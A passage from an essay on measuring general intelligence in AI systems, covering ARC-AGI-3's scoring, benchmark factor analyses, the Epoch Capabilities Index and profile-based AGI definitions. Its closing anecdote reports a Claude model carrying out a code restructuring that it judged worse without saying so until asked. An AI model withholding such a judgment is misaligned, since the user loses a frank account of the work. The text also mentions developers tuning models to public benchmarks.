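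The designers would reject this game for the actual benchmark because they require several mechanics in each environment and do not want levels that are only bigger versions of the previous one. One of the real public environments, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model, running in a harness that let it write and execute code, first wrote a program for finding a way through the maze, then another with rules for combat, and a third that predicted where the patrols would go. It also compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nobody had told it that there would be patrols, or what they would do.

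There are 25 public environments and 110 private ones. Half of the private ones are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the tasks leak. The other half are for a competition with tighter security. The private environments are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so that practice on the public set should help less. The environments are named with codes such as tu93 because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

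### Checks for novelty and luck

A new game does little to test learning if it is an old one with different colours. To check for this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50 per cent shorter than the combined length of two separately written solutions. If so, the environments were probably too similar. This check is similar to generalisation difficulty, but it uses actual programs instead of the shortest possible ones.

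The threshold is lenient, however. Suppose each game needs a program of 400 lines, or 800 lines in total. The check flags the pair only if a joint program needs 400 lines or fewer, meaning that the second game requires no additional code. A joint program of 500 lines would pass, even though anyone who had solved the first game would already have 300 of the 400 lines needed for the second. So the check can catch near-copies, but environments that pass may still have a great deal in common. The result also depends on how compactly the programs are written.

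The designers also had to rule out luck, since winning a level doesn't show learning if random play can win it too. They ran random players for up to a million steps and required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten. Where possible, they also mapped the states a player could reach and calculated the chance of winning at random, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. They tolerate occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels. For example, the chance on the first level of an environment called ls20 is 1 in 355.

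The sample game with the blocks would fail badly. Even if each of the four blocks on its second level covered only one cell of the 16 by 16 grid, random clicking would remove them all in about 530 clicks on average. This kind of search was a concern. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to stumble on a winning combination.

### The scoring formula

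ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine on which levels it completes and how many actions it takes. The human baseline $h$ for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first attempt at the game. If the machine takes $a$ actions, its score for the level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

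If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1 per cent. It would score 25 per cent with 20 actions and 100 per cent with 10.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper prints a different formula, $\min(1.15,\ h/a)^2$, which applies the cap before squaring and would allow a score of up to 132 per cent. However, the text of the same paper gives the maximum as 115 per cent, as does the current documentation. ARC Prize's list of software changes also shows that the cap on the level score went from 100 to 115 per cent in April 2026, a month after squaring was introduced. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, also treats 115 per cent as the maximum score for a level. The cap therefore applies after squaring, so a machine that needs 9 actions where people need 10 gets 115 per cent, not the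 123 per cent that the printed formula would give.

Level scores need a cap because a machine may find a shortcut. If people need 20 actions for a level and a machine finds a way to finish it in 2, its uncapped score would be 10,000 per cent, which would far outweigh its scores on other levels. But a cap of exactly 100 per cent also had a drawback. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a player who was slow on one level could never make up for it, even by easily beating the baseline on all the others.

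The score for an environment is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. If the environment has $n$ levels and the machine completes the first $k$, its score is

$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

In this example there are five levels, and the human baseline is 10 actions for each:

| Level (and weight) | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
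|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 9 | 115% | 4.60 |
| 5 | unfinished | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 8.11 and the weights add up to 15, so the machine scores 54 per cent. Its terrible performance on the first level lowered its score very little. This is deliberate, because the tutorial levels are easy and can sometimes be completed by luck. If the machine had earned 115 per cent on all four levels that it finished, the weighted average would be 77 per cent. But the first term in the formula caps the score at the completed levels' share of the total weight, which is 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent. The final score is the average over all environments.

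Five levels is only the paper's example. The design rules require at least six, and *Schema* (2026), which tests another game-playing system, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The 1 per cent score is also somewhat theoretical, because the official testers save money by stopping a model when it has used five times the human median on a level. Under the paper's testing rules, a completed level therefore scores at least about 4 per cent and a slower attempt scores nothing.

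The designers square the ratio because they thought it too generous to give 50 per cent to a machine that took twice as many actions as people. A commenter on an online forum, momom2, objected that the formula penalises performance below human level and hides any above it, so it is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a machine matches people. I think this is right about performance above human level but not below it. A machine that needs 40 per cent more actions than people still scores 51 per cent, while one that needs only about 7 per cent fewer already reaches the cap.

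### What the action count leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge plus experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score has no term for prior knowledge. If a developer trained a model on millions of similar games, the model would probably need fewer actions, and the score would not correct for this. The designers try to prevent such training with precautions such as private environments and an official leaderboard that excludes systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but these do not measure how much a model already knew.

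The score also does not account for computation. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not count as actions, so a model can work through thousands of possible moves before it makes one. Chollet's main formula left computation out as well, but he listed it, along with time, energy and risk, as a possible addition. When GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, the run cost about $17,300 for 55 environments, or roughly $315 each, whereas ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run next to the score but does not include it in the score.

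The designers acknowledge that counting only actions is an opinionated choice, and give three reasons for it. It penalises systems that blindly try everything. Taking fewer actions also means using less data and, where a wrong move can do harm, facing less danger. Finally, actions can be counted in the same way for people and machines, whereas nobody knows how to compare a minute of human thought with a minute of computation in a data centre.

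These are good reasons for counting actions, but actions are not quite the same as experience. Some teach the player how the game works, and others only carry out a plan. Suppose a level takes 40 actions even for somebody who knows it perfectly. A first-time human player takes 50, and a machine takes 60. The machine spent 20 actions exploring and the person only 10, so by that measure the machine learned half as efficiently. Its score is still $(50/60)^2$, or 69 per cent. On a long level, the moves everybody has to make can hide most of the difference in learning. A machine could also beat the baseline by planning a shorter route than people do, without having understood the game any sooner.

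Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even a machine that solved an environment might need far more exploration. Action efficiency still separates people from brute-force methods. But the best models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people once they have worked it out. For these models, the number of levels completed provides most of the information, and counting actions adds less than the designers had hoped.

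## The view that one common factor runs through benchmark scores

Researchers who hold the third view start, as Spearman did, from existing scores. They take many models' results on many benchmarks, check whether the scores rise and fall together, and treat whatever the benchmarks have in common as general ability. Legg, Hutter and Chollet instead defined intelligence first and then asked how to test for it.

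Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI also warns that part of this correlation comes from differences in when the models were released. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so two benchmarks will tend to correlate if the sample mixes old and new models. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly in a school that takes children from 5 to 16.

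### From three factors to one

In an early factor analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which had an average correlation of 0.56. They interpreted the factors as comprehension (for example, answering questions about a passage), reasoning (for example, mathematical word problems) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which is compatible with no correlation in a sample this small.

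Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. If the training caused both differences, it improved one ability at the expense of another, which a single score would hide. However, 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and many were different sizes of the same model. The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. But a Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

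Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and kept 591 for their main analysis of 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

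Ilić and Gignac give two possible reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. Models do not tire, so a test can have thousands of questions and its scores contain little noise. Ilić and Gignac also concede that their tests were less varied than a good human test battery, with nothing on spatial ability. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Three of those nine, on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so the analysis practically counted one test three times.

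The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Scores on these two sets correlated less than scores on tests of history and health. Spearman's correction for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.44. The average model answered about a third of these questions correctly, and guessing would give a quarter, so the scores may partly reflect how each model guesses.

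One factor was not enough for these data either, as a single-factor model fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but a model with that structure gave impossible results. They accepted a model with a general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten harder benchmarks, including science questions, programming and work with long documents. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores. Each benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was at least 0.77. The highest loading, 0.94, was for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is better evidence for a common factor than the earlier result because the benchmarks differ more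 from one another.

The studies used different tests and methods, so these percentages don't show that the factor has grown stronger since 2024. Krakauer got 90 per cent by applying principal component analysis to only five benchmarks and 19 models.

### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid the word "intelligence". One reason was that they had no spatial tests, and general intelligence in people shows up on both verbal and spatial tests. The more serious reason was Gignac and Szodorai's distinction between intelligence and achievement. The models may have been trained on material similar to most of the questions, and that training could also produce high scores in every subject.

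Ilić and Gignac cite a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Detterman, made after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman wanted experts in human intelligence to write a unique set of IQ tests for computers. In the stricter version, developers could not supply data or algorithms for the particular tests, so the machine would have to organise the information itself. Ilić and Gignac thought that language models might partly meet this standard, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But they noted that models often generalise poorly and make mistakes that even people of low ability avoid.

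Krakauer describes them as having settled on achievement, but they leave the question open. More factor analysis of the same kind would not answer it, because broad cramming and a general ability to reason would both make scores correlate across subjects.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Factor analysis works best on a complete table of scores, and real benchmark data are full of gaps. Nobody runs a model from 2020 on every benchmark of 2026, and developers stop reporting results on tests that their models find trivial. Educational testers have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers. Their solution is the item response model, which places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale:

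$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

$P$ is the chance of success, $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The slope $a$ determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. For a whole benchmark, $P$ is the expected score.

In this made-up example, an older model has taken only one of two benchmarks:

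| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | not tested |
| Newer model | 95% | 27% |

If both slopes are 1, the formula can be rearranged to

$$\theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. The older model's ability is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, and the newer model's is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The newer model scored 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1.0 below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3.9. The older model was not tested on the hard benchmark, but its ability is 2.9 below the difficulty, so it should score about 5 per cent.

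Suppose a third model has only one score, 50 per cent on the hard benchmark. Its ability is 3.9, so we can compare it with the older model even though they have no benchmark in common.

The comparison depends on the newer model, because no other model took both tests. If some of the easy questions had leaked into its training data and it had scored 99 per cent instead of 95, its estimated ability would be 4.6 and the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 5.6. The third model's estimated ability would also rise by 1.7, even though it had answered no more questions correctly. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent are unreliable for linking benchmarks, because a small change in the score means a large change in estimated ability. With many models and benchmarks, there are many links, so one bad score distorts the estimates less.

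### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of what a full table would contain. They estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once. They used each model's total score on a benchmark because results on individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much.

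Ho and colleagues write that a single number could capture a model's capabilities perfectly only under an assumption that is "of course not the case". They wanted to see how well the simplest single-number formula would work, and it worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. This is a mild test, since they had fitted the formula to the same scores.

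They also compared the estimated abilities with time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimated abilities predicted 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to give a better measure than picking one, although a few single benchmarks did better on very small samples.

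Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers are among the authors. Epoch AI independently runs the index that grew out of the paper, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives each model a single score and a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, which reduces the problem of weak links.

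ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of ability.

The index's numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, but sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI intends each point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is a strong assumption. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is four fifths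 of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Small differences deserve less attention. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, Fable 5.1 stood at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Fable 5.1 had gained two points, the same amount by which it had earlier trailed first place. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds results, so a model's score can shift slightly even when the model has no new results.

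In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. A high ECI ranks a model above others but does not show which tasks it can be trusted to do.

### Choosing the weights by hand

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to take a weighted average. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in its Intelligence Index. Its staff decide which tests to include and how much each one counts. In September 2026 they added a test of long office projects and a test of reasoning about PDF documents. They also gave more weight to private test sets, to make the index harder to game, and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score.

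GPQA Diamond had the highest loading in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, who used this firm's data. The best single indicator of the common factor had therefore become useless for telling the leading models apart. Such a test still takes up weight in an average but does almost nothing to distinguish the top models. The ECI can keep the test because it still connects recent models with older ones, and its flat curve at high scores gives it little influence on the ranking of the leaders.

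Replacing a test also changes the meaning of an average. An AI system that scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tests averages 70. If a harder test on which it scores 30 replaces the first, its average falls to 50, although the system is the same. An item response model estimates the new test's difficulty and adjusts for it, so in principle the estimate of the system's ability stays the same.

Choosing weights by hand still has an advantage, because the staff of Artificial Analysis can favour a test whose questions are secret or that resembles real work, while the ECI formula has no term for either. If developers trained their models on several public benchmarks, the scores would rise together, and the formula would count the rise as general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models because developers can optimise them for certain benchmarks. Developers may also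 report only their most flattering scores, and Epoch AI reduces that bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

When scores correlate as strongly as they do in these studies, most sensible weights produce similar rankings. The choice of weights matters more when models have similar overall scores but different strengths, as the top models often do.

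### A second dimension

Ho and colleagues found such differences in their own model's prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern using principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all the benchmarks listed as its main contributors had positive weights. The second was only slightly larger than expected from random data, so it might be partly noise. It separated benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, from benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of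 Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

More recent models show a related split. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. From the overall ranking alone, GPT-6 Astra would seem the better choice for both.

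Epoch AI considers two explanations for the much larger first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. This is close to the old dispute between Spearman and Thomson, except that developers are deliberately changing the systems being tested.

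Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Other researchers doubt that the common factor is a stable ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats it largely as a stand-in for model size, and Krakauer found in a tiny sample that the factor weakened when models trained to reason in steps arrived.

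Researchers could test between the two explanations by finding an unusual ability that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use with people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected under the deep explanation.

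But scores on the image version of one of the three, Raven's matrices, correlated with the same average at only 0.09. In this test, the test-taker completes a grid of abstract patterns. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49 per cent of the image puzzles, while GPT-5 solved only 28 per cent. The weak correlation is surprising because psychologists regard Raven's matrices as a classic test of fluid ability. Poor vision may partly explain it, since models generally did better when the puzzles consisted of text. With only ten models, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of more than 0.6.

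## The view that general ability is a profile of separate abilities

In 2025 GPT-5 could solve competition problems in mathematics, but without outside help it could not remember a phone number from one session to the next. An average would give such a system the same score as one that is mediocre at everything, although the two are suited to different work. Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore test abilities separately and report each score. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis similarly said that current models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be consistent across all cognitive tasks.

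### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They argue that people are the only example of general intelligence, so they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the model, is a co-author. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the model has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They group the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that passes every test scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI.

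The table gives one example of a test from each domain, with the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in a school physics exam | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
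| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a grid of abstract patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech against background noise | 0 | 6 |
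| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities, each worth 1 to 6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Some tasks have a pass mark. For example, a system must score 86 per cent on a benchmark of logic problems, which is about the human level, to earn the 2 points for deduction.

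The testers measure induction with private sets of Raven's matrices, presented once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. In each format, a system gets no points for scoring below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points at or above the 90th percentile. Another point in the same domain comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work out from feedback when the rule has changed.

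The tests of memory storage always start a new session between learning and recall, with external tools switched off. A system might read about several invented people and then, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, have to say which one is the botanist. Or it might learn a named cipher and later have to encrypt a message given only the cipher's name. GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests.

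Pass marks mean that a small change in performance can cause a large change in score. A model can earn all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts) if it gives false answers to 4.9 per cent of the questions in a factual quiz, but it earns none at 5.1 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to express uncertainty about which abilities matter most. They give on-the-spot reasoning no extra weight because, although tests of it strongly predict people's results on other mental tests, this may not hold for machines. Within domains, however, the weights differ. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, so the total still depends on many judgements about importance.

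Other researchers have derived different weights from the same human model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses only five domains and gives half of the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A machine with no body that passed every mental test would score 50 per cent under this weighting and 100 per cent under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that AI researchers cannot redraw the psychologists' domains to suit a favourite system, which gives the definition some stability. However, they do choose the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the rule for combining the scores.

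### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for 17 of these points. Another 10 came from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. General knowledge and working memory added 3. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed added nothing.

This makes the total a poor guide to when a system might reach 100. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while progress on memory storage is zero, because there is no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, are more optimistic and expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, puts the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of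 2030. A system cannot reach 95 without at least half marks for memory storage, so this forecast depends mainly on progress in an ability that had not improved at all.

These scores are more than a year old. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using their figures in November 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed in 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 if it ran in a harness, especially on memory, but would not reach 100 per cent. The published profiles are useful for working through the method, but they don't show what the leading models at the end of 2026 can do.

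### Four verdicts on one profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power, which suggests a stricter rule than adding up the scores.

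Three stricter rules are in common use. With ten scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$, they are

$$\text{geometric} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10} \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{10}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 1/s_i} \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i s_i$$

As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. The harmonic mean involves dividing by zero, but it can naturally be taken as 0 because it approaches 0 as any score does. The table shows the effect of changing only the memory storage score.

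| Memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (published) | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| 10% | 58 | 49 | 37 | 10 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| Left out | 63 | 58 | 53 | 30 |

When memory storage is included, GPT-5 scores either more than halfway to AGI or at or near zero, depending on which of the three means is used. Excluding memory storage brings the means within about ten points of each other.

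The stricter rules also exaggerate small changes near zero. The smallest possible improvement is one point, or 10 per cent of a domain. If GPT-5 had passed the short-story test and failed every other test of memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 49.

### Averaging over the rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid depending on any one rule. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all belong to a single family:

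$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati's score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

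$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent. Fourati worked from an earlier version of the profile, in which GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58.

To avoid dividing by zero, Fourati replaces each score of zero with a millionth of full marks. The paper therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, when the true value is 0. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 4. The replacement hardly affects the coherence score, which would still be about 22 with real zeros.

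The range of $p$ has a much larger effect. GPT-5 scores practically nothing for almost every $p$ below 0, so the 24 is roughly half of its average over the rules between 0 and 1, which is about 46. Averaging from −3 to 1 would give about 12. Fourati stops at −1 because under very strict rules the score depends only on the weakest domain. That is a sensible reason to set a limit, but it doesn't single out −1, so the score still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of a range rather than a single rule.

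Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent, are much closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles, and the arithmetic mean might then have looked like the better match.

In a second example, Fourati applies the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro gets 67 per cent. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can remember something from an earlier session. Fourati accepts that the result covers only the abilities in the set, but this is a serious limitation for a measure that is meant to expose missing abilities, since leaving out a model's weakest ability raises its score.

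The overall score also depends on how finely the list divides abilities, because nearly any system would have a zero somewhere on a long enough list. GPT-5 got 60 per cent for auditory processing because of its speech recognition and voice, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds within words. If we take a weighted geometric mean inside this domain as well, the 60 per cent falls to about 1 per cent.

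### What could justify a rule

The best rule for combining the domain scores depends on how tasks draw on abilities. Suppose each task needs only one of the ten abilities, all ten are needed equally often, and a score of 40 per cent in a domain means succeeding at 40 per cent of its tasks. Then the arithmetic mean equals the share of tasks that the system completes. If every task instead needs all ten abilities, a system that lacks one completes no tasks, and the arithmetic mean badly overstates its performance.

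Real jobs lie between these extremes. A model can translate a letter without remembering last week, but it can't manage a project for months without memory or some substitute for it. One could choose a rule by checking which best predicts success at a given kind of work. The best rule would probably differ between kinds of work, which is a reason to keep the profile and compare it with the demands of each task.

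Fourati offers a different justification, from human psychology. People's abilities depend on one another, and extreme imbalance tends to go with impairment. But standard IQ tests add up subtest scores, which works tolerably well because most people's profiles are fairly even. If all ten scores were 60, every rule in the table would give 60. The choice of rule matters for machines because their profiles are so uneven, and human data can't settle which rule to use.

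The stricter rules also give absurd results for some people. A blind person would score 0 for visual processing, and therefore 0 overall under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, even though blind people clearly have general intelligence. A strict rule may suit an employer who needs every ability on the list, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. The choice of rule does not affect the definition of AGI itself, because all four rules give 100 per cent only when every domain is at 100.

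### Google DeepMind's faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a profile of ten faculties with no total score. Their co-author Shane Legg had earlier helped to define intelligence as a single weighted average. The paper draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as psychological testing. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

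Burnell and colleagues don't treat mathematics as a separate faculty, and they put factual knowledge under memory. They want to measure speed throughout but not count it as a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They leave this problem to the designers of each test, but require that people taking the test have the same tools.

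Instead of setting pass marks, Burnell and colleagues would give the same private tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the ten scores were normally distributed and correlated with one another at 0.5, about the level psychologists find between mental tests, only one person in 11 would be. So a machine could fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most people. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that their own score of 100 per cent represents mastery of every domain, not merely a college education.

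So far the framework is a plan. Its profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Human categories and machine abilities

The main objection to any such profile is that its categories come from studies of people. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from differences in people's test scores. They treat two abilities as separate when some people are good at one and poor at the other. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not affect the correlations, however essential it was, and a machine might lack it.

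*A bad definition of AGI*, an essay from October 2025, gives a possible example of a failure that is hard to assign to any of the ten domains. Its author asked a Claude model to restructure some code, and the model followed the instructions exactly but made the code more confusing. When the author asked whether the change had been a good idea, the model said no. Most human colleagues would have mentioned this earlier.

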